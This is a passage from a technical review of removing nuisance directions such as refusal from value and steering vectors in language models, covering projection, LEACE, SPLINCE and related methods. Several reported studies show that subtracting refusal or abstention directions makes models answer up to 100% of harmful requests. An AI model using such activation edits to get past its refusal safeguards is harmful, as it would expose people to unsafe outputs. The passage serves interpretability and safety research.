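The estimate of r contains some of the value, just as d contains some refusal. The estimate is only 1.8 degrees from the true r, but d has a score of 4.62 along it, and the projection subtracts all of that. This takes about 0.14 off the second coordinate and leaves (−0.02, 0.66). The length falls from 0.80 to about 0.66, and the cosine with v falls from 0.80 to about 0.78.

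| Prompt | Score after removing the true r | Score after removing the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither V nor R | 0 | 0 |
| V only | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| R only | 0 | −0.31 |
| V and R | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The scores use the remaining direction, scaled to length one. Refusal now lowers the value score, whereas it originally raised it. The gap between the lowest-scoring prompt with the value and the highest-scoring prompt without it has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.47. A threshold at 0.2 would still label every prompt correctly, but only because the toy data have no noise.

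The fix is to estimate the refusal direction on other prompts, chosen so that the value is equally common among the refused and answered ones. The difference that was 0.7 − 0.3 is then zero, so the estimate points exactly along r and the projection again leaves (0, 0.8).

### Abstention and refusal

In real models v is unknown, so researchers judge projections by how they affect the model's behaviour. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied two ways a model declines to answer. It may refuse because a request is harmful, or abstain because it cannot know the answer.

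The abstention direction is the leading component of three difference-in-means vectors, each computed between the unanswerable and answerable questions in one dataset. The three datasets covered missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. The refusal direction came from 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. Steering with the two directions produces recognisably different answers. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama-3.1-8B replied under abstention steering that there was no record of any such person, and under refusal steering that it couldn't provide information on that.

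Subtracting either direction made the models answer harmful requests. Lim and colleagues then projected each direction out of the other, rescaled the result to its original length, and repeated the test on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage each model answered.

| Model | Abstention subtracted | Same, after removing refusal | Refusal subtracted | Same, after removing abstention |
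|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 | 87 | 84 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72 | 40 | 98 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 42 | 76 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 64 | 83 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89 | 43 | 96 | 79 |

Without steering, the models answered 1% to 5% of the requests, and steering with a random direction raised this to at most 11%. Each model was tested with only one random direction, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

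Projecting out the refusal direction weakened the abstention direction's effect on refusal in four of the five models, but didn't come close to removing it in any of them. A direction estimated entirely from harmless questions still made every model answer at least 40% of harmful requests after its refusal component was removed. The projected directions were rescaled, so shorter vectors can't explain the drops. The refusal direction is less certain because the harmful and benign prompts used to estimate it came from different datasets and may also differ in topic.

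### Removing what makes a vector work

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) used projection in *Where Steering Signals Come From* to find out why some steering vectors work. Across 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning dogs or using many emoji, vectors steered best when they came from the moment just before the model produced the behaviour. One prompt for mentioning dogs stopped at "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors averaged over finished answers were usually weaker. Ye and colleagues suspected that these vectors sometimes worked because the average also included moments when the model was about to continue the behaviour.

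To test this, they took the first principal component of the differences between target and non-target prompts at those moments and projected it out of the answer-based vectors. Vectors from answers alone lost 3 to 7 percentage points of steering success in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors from prompts and answers together lost 8 to 22 points, with success in Gemma falling from 52% to 31%.

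Vectors built from prompts and answers seem to depend far more on the removed component than vectors built from answers alone, but they also started from higher rates. They lost 35% to 41% of their starting rate, compared with 26% to 36% for answers alone, and in Qwen the proportional losses were nearly equal. Each score is the best over a range of layers and strengths, so the shortening of the vectors is unlikely to explain the drop.

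The interpretation is less secure. The removed component was estimated from examples of the target behaviour, so it would steer towards that behaviour whatever else it represented. Removing it from another vector for the same behaviour was therefore bound to weaken that vector's effect. The same problem arises when a refusal direction is estimated from prompts in which the value also varies. A weaker effect after projection then shows that the two vectors share a component, but not that this component is the nuisance signal.

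### Removing refusal from steering vectors

Steering with value and character vectors often changes refusal behaviour as a side effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely) by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

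A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction strongly predicted these side effects. For one attack, which tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable sentence, the correlation between this cosine and the effect of steering was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the attack more successful.

Li and colleagues then projected the refusal direction out of each vector before adding it to the model. If the refusal component had caused the side effects, they should have nearly vanished, but on average they shrank by only 11% in the smallest model and by 15% to 25% in the others. In Qwen2.5-14B under the same attack, the average change in the attack's success rate fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Some of this reduction may have occurred because projection shortens the vectors and the formula does not rescale them, though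 a vector with a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction would shorten by only 5%.

The cosine can thus predict a side effect almost perfectly even though the component it measures causes only a fraction of that effect. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that vectors that oppose the refusal direction probably also oppose other safety-related directions, which a single projection leaves in place. The second is that later layers can rebuild a refusal component from a vector that had none when it was added. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

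### Learning which direction to remove

Two members of the same team later tried choosing the direction by its effect on the model's outputs. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) start with a random unit vector, project it out of the steering vector, rescale the result, and run the model with it. They then adjust the unit vector to make words typical of refusal more likely on harmful prompts. They require that the steered model's answers on prompts about the target behaviour stay close to those the original vector produces, and that refusals of harmless prompts not increase.

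They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness against seven kinds of attack, three of which were not used in training. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
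| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the damage across the three models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the two Qwen models. On average, the vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model.

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough in a test with the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing two learned directions lowered attack success slightly further but cut the intended effect by more than half, and removing four or eight was no safer than removing one. The problem with the earlier projections may therefore have been which directions they removed, more than how many. The best direction to remove also depends on the vector. Learned directions for different behaviours had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, and removing their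 average from a sycophancy vector undid only about half of its side effect.

The success rates below the unsteered baseline are a warning for anyone trying to find a value. Removing contamination should bring a model back to its baseline, so the corrected vectors must be doing something more. Projection can add a signal as well as remove one, because it subtracts a multiple of the chosen direction. Suppose that refusal is (1, 0) and a steering vector is (0, 1), which contains no refusal. Projecting out the unit vector (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, 0.36), which has a substantial refusal component. An optimiser that is free to choose the direction can therefore use projection to add components that improve its objective.

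Added refusal can't be the full explanation, because in Qwen2.5-7B the corrected vectors lowered the success of most attacks at both positive and negative strengths. The learned direction is not an estimate of refusal. The method is a good way to make a steering vector safer, but it doesn't produce a purer measure of corrigibility.

### Surface cues in a risk-taking direction

Projection can also show how much of a candidate direction reflects wording. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, estimated directions for risk-taking in four models. Some came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", some from the model's choices in a card game and a balloon game, and some from descriptions of adventurous people. They then built twelve directions for surface cues, including large quantities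 and answer formats, and projected all twelve out of each risk-taking direction.

The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on how the models played. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity cues, which suggests that the vectors had mainly been pushing the models to pick large numbers. Vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%. In this game, taking a risk means flipping more cards, so removing quantity may also have removed some of the vectors' real effect on risk-taking.

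The experiment also shows why testing nuisances one at a time can mislead. The vectors from risk descriptions changed how the models answered personality questionnaires, and so did two other families of vector. Removing either of those families alone left an average of 72% of the risk vectors' effect, while removing both left 7%. For vectors from broad personality profiles, the figures were 76% and 33%.

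### Why a small cosine does not prove independence

After r is projected out of a vector, the cosine between the cleaned vector and r is always zero. If r is the refusal direction, the fact that a cleaned value direction is orthogonal to refusal is therefore not evidence about the model. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits a concept direction into a shared part and a part orthogonal to it, but treats exact orthogonality as an idealisation and does not assume that the true components are orthogonal.

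A small cosine before projection is more informative, but it only measures the angle between two directions, not whether the things they represent occur together. In the toy dataset, the first and second axes have a cosine of zero, yet scores along them have a correlation of 0.45 across the prompts because the value and refusal tend to coincide. Information about the nuisance can therefore remain in other directions even after a perfect projection. In this dataset, someone who sees only the second coordinate can still guess correctly 70% of the time whether a prompt was refused.

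The cosine between two directions also does not determine their effects on later layers. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the abstention and refusal directions in Llama had a cosine of 0.25, so projecting either one out of the other removed 6% of its squared length. Removing refusal from the abstention direction lowered the model's answer rate on harmful requests by one percentage point, while removing abstention from the refusal direction lowered it by 19 points. The effect also varied between models with similar cosines. Removing refusal from the abstention direction lowered the answer rate by 46 points in Gemma 2, where the cosine was 0.30, and by 12 points in Tulu-3-DPO, a model built on Llama, where the cosine was 0.32.

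Kocielnik and colleagues found that two families of vectors depended on each other even though their directions barely overlapped. One family came from instructions and the other from the models' own choices. Each kept about 92% of its effect on behaviour when the researchers projected the other family out of its vectors. When they instead removed the other family from the model's activations at every layer and token, the instruction vectors kept 61% of their effect and the choice vectors 40%. The two families enter the model along separate directions, but later layers seem to carry them along some of the same ones. Some of these shared directions may only serve to produce a numerical answer.

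## Erasing a label while keeping the rest

Erasure starts from a label, such as whether the model refused each prompt, and aims to change the activations so that a given kind of probe can no longer predict that label. Projecting out the nuisance direction doesn't guarantee this. In the toy dataset, the second coordinate remains after projection and still helps a linear probe predict refusal, because refusal and the value tend to coincide. Erasing the refusal label therefore also removes some of the value signal.

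### When a linear probe does no better than a constant

A linear probe computes a score b + w·h from an activation h. *LEACE* (2023) defines a label as *linearly guarded* if no such probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the separate losses.

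A label is linearly guarded exactly when it has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activations. For a label z that is 1 for a share p of the prompts and 0 for the others, the covariance is

s = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the two groups. Zero covariance thus means that the groups have the same mean.

With a convex loss, no linear probe can beat a constant guess if the refused and answered prompts have the same mean activation. Convexity makes the probe's average loss on each group at least its loss at that group's mean. When the means are equal, the probe gives the same score at both, so its overall loss is at least that of guessing that score for every prompt.

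If the means differ, some probe can always beat a constant guess. Under squared error, adding the weights w = ηs to the best constant guess lowers the expected loss by about 2η|s|² for small positive η.

### LEACE

An edit of the form h′ = Ph + b, with a fixed matrix P and vector b, changes the covariance from s to Ps, so erasure requires only that Ps = 0. This condition constrains the *kernel* of P, the set of vectors that P maps to zero, but not its *range*, the space of its outputs. The range of an orthogonal projection is at right angles to its kernel, but an oblique (slanted) projection with the same kernel erases the label just as completely.

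LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to change the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It first whitens them, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then projects out the covariance with the label orthogonally and undoes the whitening. For a single label, the three steps reduce to

h′ = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s]

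where μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix. The first bracket is the least-squares prediction of the label from the activation, relative to its average. LEACE thus estimates the label from all the coordinates and moves the activation along s by a matching amount. Orthogonal projection also moves the activation along s, but it sets the amount by the score along s alone, which includes anything else that varies in that direction.

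*LEACE* illustrates the difference with two features. The first feature, X₁, and the label Z are independent, and each equals −1 or +1. The second feature is X₂ = X₁ + Z, so all the information about Z is in X₂. Orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero, which is a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which is independent of Z, and the mean squared change is 1.

Iterative nullspace projection, which preceded these methods, trains a linear classifier to predict the label, projects the classifier's weight vector out of the activations, and repeats. When used to erase part-of-speech labels from BERT, an early language model, it removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE erased the labels by removing only 17 dimensions.

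Using LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap in how well the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased data. LEACE makes the average representation the same for men and women across all biographies, but representations of men and women within one profession may still differ, and a refitted classifier can use this difference.

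The researchers also erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Both methods remove the same linear information, so much of the orthogonal method's extra loss probably comes from damage to other information, although that method also lacked LEACE's correction for the mean. LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen activations, and at some layers they grew until the model failed. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection fixed this without undoing the erasure.

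The least-squares property requires the whitening step. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses a "LEACE-style" eraser without whitening. This eraser is an orthogonal projection and should be judged as one.

### SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the activations close to the originals but gives no special protection to the target. If the target's covariance with the activations points in a similar direction to the nuisance's, much of it may disappear. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLINCE to prevent this. It chooses the projection P that changes the activations least while satisfying two conditions:

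P·Cov(h, nuisance) = 0

P·Cov(h, target) = Cov(h, target)

The first condition erases the nuisance label, and the second preserves the target's covariance exactly. Both can hold unless the two covariances point along the same line.

In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" rather than "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual gender score, which separates words like "waiter" and "waitress". They tried to erase the stereotype from the last layer while keeping factual gender. Before erasure, each unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. All three erasure methods reduced this multiplier to between 0.79 and 0.88, slightly below 1, the value for no effect. The table gives the corresponding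 multiplier for factual gender.

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 15.71 | 20.20 | 19.02 |
| Orthogonal projection | 5.90 | 4.81 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 12.14 | 16.32 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 24.27 | 33.24 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept far more of the factual effect than the other methods, but the multiplier still rose above its original value in both Llama 2 models and fell in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance evidently does not ensure that the model uses it in the same way.

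On WinoBias, a test of whether a model can link a pronoun to the right profession, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models. Holstege and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise professors' biographies after erasing gender, and toxic comments after erasing language. They varied the correlation between the target and the nuisance in the training data, then tested on data where the two were unrelated. SPLINCE's advantage grew as the training correlation increased, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of target and nuisance where the classifier did worst.

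According to the SPLINCE paper, the method prioritizes preserving the target covariance over keeping edits small, so it can distort the activations considerably. The paper also reports that the method sometimes fails in middle layers. Researchers often look for values in those layers.

### Why a refitted classifier ignores the range

LEACE, SPLINCE and the orthogonal projection have the same kernel and differ only in range. Holstege and colleagues prove that this difference can't affect the predictions of an unregularised linear classifier refitted after erasure, provided its loss has a single best solution.

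To see why, let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. For any activation h, the difference Ah − h lies in the kernel, so B turns it into zero. Therefore

B(Ah) = Bh

and one can compute B's output from A's, or A's from B's in the same way. A probe with weights w on B's output gives the score

w·(Bh) = w·(BAh) = (Bᵀw)·(Ah)

which is also the score of a linear probe on A's output. Every score available after one projection is thus available after the other, and the best classifier makes the same predictions in both cases.

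Regularisation breaks this equivalence because it penalises large weights, and the same score may need larger weights in one range than in another. Holstege and colleagues regularised their refitted classifiers. All three methods left the same amount of target information, so SPLINCE's advantage in those two tests reflects how easily the classifiers could use it. The range also matters when later components are not refitted, as in a running language model, where the later layers keep their old weights.

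### The toy dataset after erasure

In the toy dataset, the difference in means between refused and answered prompts is 10r + 0.4v. Without noise, LEACE can compute R perfectly from the activation, so it subtracts this whole difference from every refused prompt. Up to a constant shift, what remains is

h′ = (V − 0.4R)·v

All the activations now lie on a line in the direction of the true value vector, at 0 for prompts with neither V nor R, 1 for V only, −0.4 for R only and 0.6 for both. Refused and answered prompts both average 0.3, as linear guarding requires.

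After erasure, the difference in means for the value is (1 − 0.4 × 0.4)v = 0.84v, so its direction is exact and 84% of its length remains. In general, the remaining share is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two labels, here 0.4. With a correlation of 0.9, only 19% would remain.

Pont and Garth (2026) measure this kind of loss as *interference* in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. They score a concept by how much a fitted probe improves on a constant guess, erase a second concept with LEACE, and compute the fraction of the score that is lost. With squared error, the interference of refusal with the value in the toy dataset is 0.16. It would still be 0.16 if r and v were at right angles, because here it depends only on how often the labels coincide. High interference therefore doesn't prove that a model represents two concepts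 along overlapping directions.

Pont and Garth also trained a transformation to reduce interference before applying existing erasers. The transformation raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points at comparable leakage. This helps classification, but a direction found in the transformed space may not correspond to a direction in the model.

SPLINCE gives a very different result because it preserves the value's covariance with the activations. This covariance is proportional to the original difference in means, (4.6, 0.8), which includes four units of refusal, so SPLINCE's output must lie along that direction. The table compares SPLINCE with LEACE and with projecting out the estimated refusal direction.

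| Method | What remains | Unit direction | Cosine with v | Length of value difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0.78·(V − 0.4R) | (−0.03, 1.00) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | V − 0.4R | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| SPLINCE | 5.56·(V − 0.4R) | (0.99, 0.17) | 0.73 | 4.67 |

All three methods leave the same quantity, V − 0.4R, scaled by different amounts along different directions. With a cutoff halfway between the group means, each method labels the value correctly for every prompt, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which one has the right direction. Any of them can be used to predict whether a text expresses the value. But for steering, or for comparison with other value directions, SPLINCE would give a vector that is almost purely refusal.

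This follows from SPLINCE's definition. For a yes-or-no target, preserving the covariance means preserving the difference in means exactly, so SPLINCE cannot correct a contaminated difference in means. It can safely preserve a covariance estimated from prompts in which refusal and the value are independent, but on those prompts the difference in means already equals v before any erasure.

### Noise, dimensions and sample size

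LEACE finds v exactly in the toy dataset only because there is no noise. It has to combine both coordinates to predict refusal and cancel the value. When there is noise, using the second coordinate adds error to the prediction, so LEACE relies more on the first and subtracts part of the value along with refusal. The table shows the effect of adding independent noise to both coordinates, with unlimited data.

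| Standard deviation of noise | Cosine of value difference with v | Length of value difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Even in the last row, refused and answered prompts are about ten standard deviations apart, so a probe would almost never confuse them. But because the refusal signal is ten times as long as the value signal, an error of 4.5% of its length shifts the estimated value difference by nearly half a unit. As the noise increases further, the cosine approaches 0.78, the same as with orthogonal projection.

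*LEACE* also describes a version for data in which every prompt has a known nuisance label:

h′ = h − (μ₁ − μ₀)(z − p)

This version subtracts the difference in means according to the actual label instead of a predicted one, which leaves the residual from a regression of the activations on the label. In the toy dataset, the value difference is then 0.84·v on average at any noise level. A researcher estimating a value direction usually knows which prompts the model refused, so this version is the better choice. However, using the label itself in the correction creates a risk of leakage, which a later section covers.

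Extra dimensions can help LEACE. If they contain the same noise, the regression can use them to cancel it, which moves the estimate back towards v. But they also make the quantities LEACE needs harder to estimate. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. When there are fewer prompts than dimensions, a linear probe can typically fit any labelling of the prompts perfectly, so success on those prompts means little.

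Even the difference in means is hard to estimate at this size. Suppose the toy refusal signal sits in 4,096 dimensions, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a researcher has 200 refused and 200 answered prompts. The sampling error is about 0.1 per coordinate, so the error vector has a length of about 6.4, compared with 10.2 for the true difference. Projecting out the estimate would leave a refusal difference of about 5.4 on new prompts. With 20,000 prompts in each group, about 0.6 would remain. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the error is usually smaller.

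On the prompts used to fit the eraser, the covariance is zero by construction. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spatially extended a galaxy is. The largest remaining covariance on the training data was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which confirms that the arithmetic is correct. Measuring how well the erasure generalises requires computing the covariance on held-out prompts.

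### What nonlinear probes can still read

Linear guarding equalises the means of two groups, but the groups can still differ in spread or shape. After LEACE, the toy prompts that the model answered are at 0 and 1, and those it refused are at −0.4 and 0.6. A nonlinear probe that learns these four positions can identify every refusal.

Even a single cutoff at 0.3, which separates prompts with the value from those without it, identifies refusal correctly 70% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn a weight of zero. But no erasure method can leave the value perfectly readable and also stop people from using it to guess a correlated label.

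In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much nonlinear information remains in practice. They took middle-layer activations from 13 language models and erased one of three labels (sycophancy, gender or response safety), giving 39 cases. After LEACE, a newly trained nonlinear probe was still 18.6 percentage points more accurate on average than always guessing the more common label. Its accuracy fell to chance in only five cases.

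The amount of label information that survived erasure varied greatly between concepts. Avitan and colleagues applied a second projection after LEACE to remove the two directions in which the groups' variances differed most. The probe's accuracy was then 56.3% for sycophancy, compared with 56.0% for the constant guess. It was still 14.8 points above the constant guess for gender and 11.5 points above it for safety. Safety is the closest of the three concepts to refusal, so a nonlinear trace of a refusal label would probably survive erasure too.

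Their own method, MANCE, then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and shifts each activation slightly against it, moving only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. Combined with both projections, MANCE reduced the average advantage of a new probe to zero in the 37 cases where accuracy on a second, protected concept fell by no more than three points. A different probe might still recover the label. *LEACE* conjectures that guarding against every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

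Nonlinear information about the label that remains after erasure matters little for a difference in means, because averaging is linear. It matters more for clustering, nonlinear probes and a running model, whose later layers are nonlinear. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, a linear probe could read the erased galaxy measure almost as well as before once the model had applied just one more attention step, which moves information between positions. The model may have recomputed the measure from other information or formed a different representation of it, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

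## Estimating a nuisance that has no label

Erasure needs a nuisance label for every prompt. Researchers often suspect that something besides the target varies in their data but cannot measure it for each prompt. The procedures in this section estimate the nuisance from the data without labels. Each relies on an assumption, such as that the target is absent from a certain set of texts, and misestimates the nuisance if the assumption is false.

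### Principal components of neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral text to clean a set of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They proceeded in five steps:

1. The model wrote short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. There were 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all.
2. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
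3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and kept the largest principal components that together explained 50% of the variance.
5. They projected these components out of each emotion vector.

The procedure assumes that whatever varies most in neutral text has nothing to do with emotion. The projection removes some of the emotion signal if emotion is partly represented in the same directions, and it leaves in place any nuisance that doesn't vary in the neutral text.

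Suppose the prompts without the value in the toy dataset serve as neutral text. Their activations are (0, 0) and (10, 0), so their only principal component is r. But if the model had answered all of them, every activation would be (0, 0) and there would be no component to remove. Everyday neutral transcripts probably contain few refusals. Even if they contained some, the leading components could miss refusal, because Reblitz-Richardson found it in the lowest tenth of directions by variance in OLMo-3.

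Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the emotion vectors were related to the model's preferences among 64 activities. They asked the model how it would feel about each activity and scored its activations on the words describing the activity against each emotion vector. Scores on "blissful" correlated at 0.71 with the activities' Elo ratings, and scores on "hostile" at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" on the descriptions of half the activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, while steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, an emotion vector's correlation with preference predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

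These results provide little evidence about the value of the cleaning step. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations, but that the uncleaned vectors gave the same qualitative findings.

### What replications show about the cleaning

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B with new stories and 500 neutral dialogues. The projection removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors. The same number of random directions would remove at most about 11% on average, because 500 dialogues have at most 499 principal components and Gemma's activations have 4,608 dimensions. Some extra overlap is normal in real activations, but the removed part could include emotion as well as confounds.

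Human ratings give a rough check on the cleaning. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). In Hollowell's vectors, the first principal component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.68 before cleaning and 0.72 after. The second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.62 before and 0.67 after. Cleaning therefore did not destroy these two dimensions, but the gains are small given that the comparison used 45 emotions. In a version that used only the fixed vectors that represent tokens before Gemma's first layer, cleaning raised the valence correlation from 0.38 to 0.48 and lowered the arousal correlation from 0.28 to 0.18.

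Other choices made a larger difference. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median arousal correlation fell to 0.43. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that it also matters which model writes the stories. The paper used nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories, with the same 50% rule. In Apertus-8B, the highest arousal correlation at any layer was 0.17 with stories written by Apertus and 0.45 with stories written by Gemma. Valence was more robust, peaking at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude.

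In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared raw and cleaned vectors in two small Qwen2.5 models. They estimated eight emotion directions from labelled texts and the neutral components from 12,810 other texts. Cleaning made the directions better at recognising emotions and brought their valence direction closer to a separately estimated direction for positive and negative sentiment. Steering along the cleaned valence direction had a larger effect than steering along any of 50 random directions, while steering along the raw one did not. But cleaning didn't consistently help probes that predicted sentiment. The comparison also favours the cleaned directions, because Khan and colleagues used only those to choose the layer for each model.

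Many other studies use this step without testing it. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extends it to images. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) reports that cleaned directions ranked the correct emotion 3.9th out of 23 on average, where chance would give 12th. The cleaned directions therefore carry information about emotion, but without a comparison with the raw directions, this result doesn't show that cleaning helped.

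Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, found nearly the same links to preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as in Claude, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But steering had the opposite effect, with "content" lowering the ratings by 4.6 points and "hostile" raising them by 0.7. Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, because steering with positive emotions made the model rate unsafe activities much lower. If so, removing the neutral components left in place the kind of nuisance that value researchers worry about. This explanation is doubtful, because both shifts are tiny beside the 689-point gap between the most and least preferred categories of activity, and an earlier, smaller run on the same model gave the expected sign for all ten emotions tested.

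If a researcher already suspects a particular nuisance, neutral text may not be enough. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post about sycophancy, applies the 50% rule to emotion vectors in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B and then uses a separate projection to distinguish positive emotion from compliance.

The average activation on neutral text differs from the principal components, which describe how neutral texts vary. *Sparse Autoencoder Emotion Analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, an informal test, computed a single neutral direction but disabled the step that projects it out because the model's output became garbled. The post attributes this to subtracting the shared average twice, since it had already been removed from the emotion vectors. A true projection cannot subtract it twice, because it only sets the remaining component along that direction to zero. The code may have subtracted a fixed vector instead.

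Similar correlations in two studies also don't mean that their vectors match. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) varied eight details of one extraction method, including the layer, the token position and the number of samples. The patterns of similarity among the resulting emotion vectors correlated at only about 0.02 to 0.03.

### Normalising within clusters

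The emotion studies had labels for the target. Cluster-Norm, a method from 2024, was designed for searches in which neither the target nor the nuisance has a label.

It builds on contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that tracks whether a statement is true. The input is a set of contrast pairs, such as a film review followed by the claim that it is positive and the same review followed by the claim that it is negative. A probe gives each member of a pair a probability of being true. Training pushes the two probabilities to add up to one and to differ from each other. A probe for truth would meet both conditions, but so would probes for other features. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added one of two random words to each prompt and found that the probes often learned to recognise the word.

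Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, remove such distractions before training the probe:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair.
2. Group the pairs by clustering these averages.
3. Within each cluster, standardise the "positive" members to mean zero and variance one, and do the same separately for the "negative" members.
4. Train the probe on the standardised pairs.

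Clustering the averages is meant to avoid removing the target signal along with the nuisance. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so the pair's average should contain no information about which one it is. A nuisance that both statements share, such as an added word, remains in the average.

The table gives the accuracy of two kinds of probe in Mistral-7B. The principal component probe uses the direction in which the pair differences vary most.

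| Distraction | Probe | Standardised together | Standardised by cluster | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Contrast-consistent | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random word | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| A character's opinion | Contrast-consistent | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| A character's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. It made no real difference in another test, which changed the instructions instead of adding a distraction. Telling the model to take each claim literally raised the principal component probe's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.79 with or without clustering. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the method cannot separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

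The method would be hard to apply to values. Suppose each pair contains the same situation with two different answers, one of which expresses the value. If the model treats both as requests to refuse, subtracting one activation from the other cancels the 10 units of refusal. Clustering then helps only if refusal also interacts with other features, which is how Laurito and colleagues explain the effect of the random words. If the model instead refuses only when the value is present, every pair has the same average, 0.5v + 5r, so all the pairs fall into one cluster. The difference within each pair is v + 10r, with a sign that depends on the order of the answers, so the method cannot distinguish the value from refusal.

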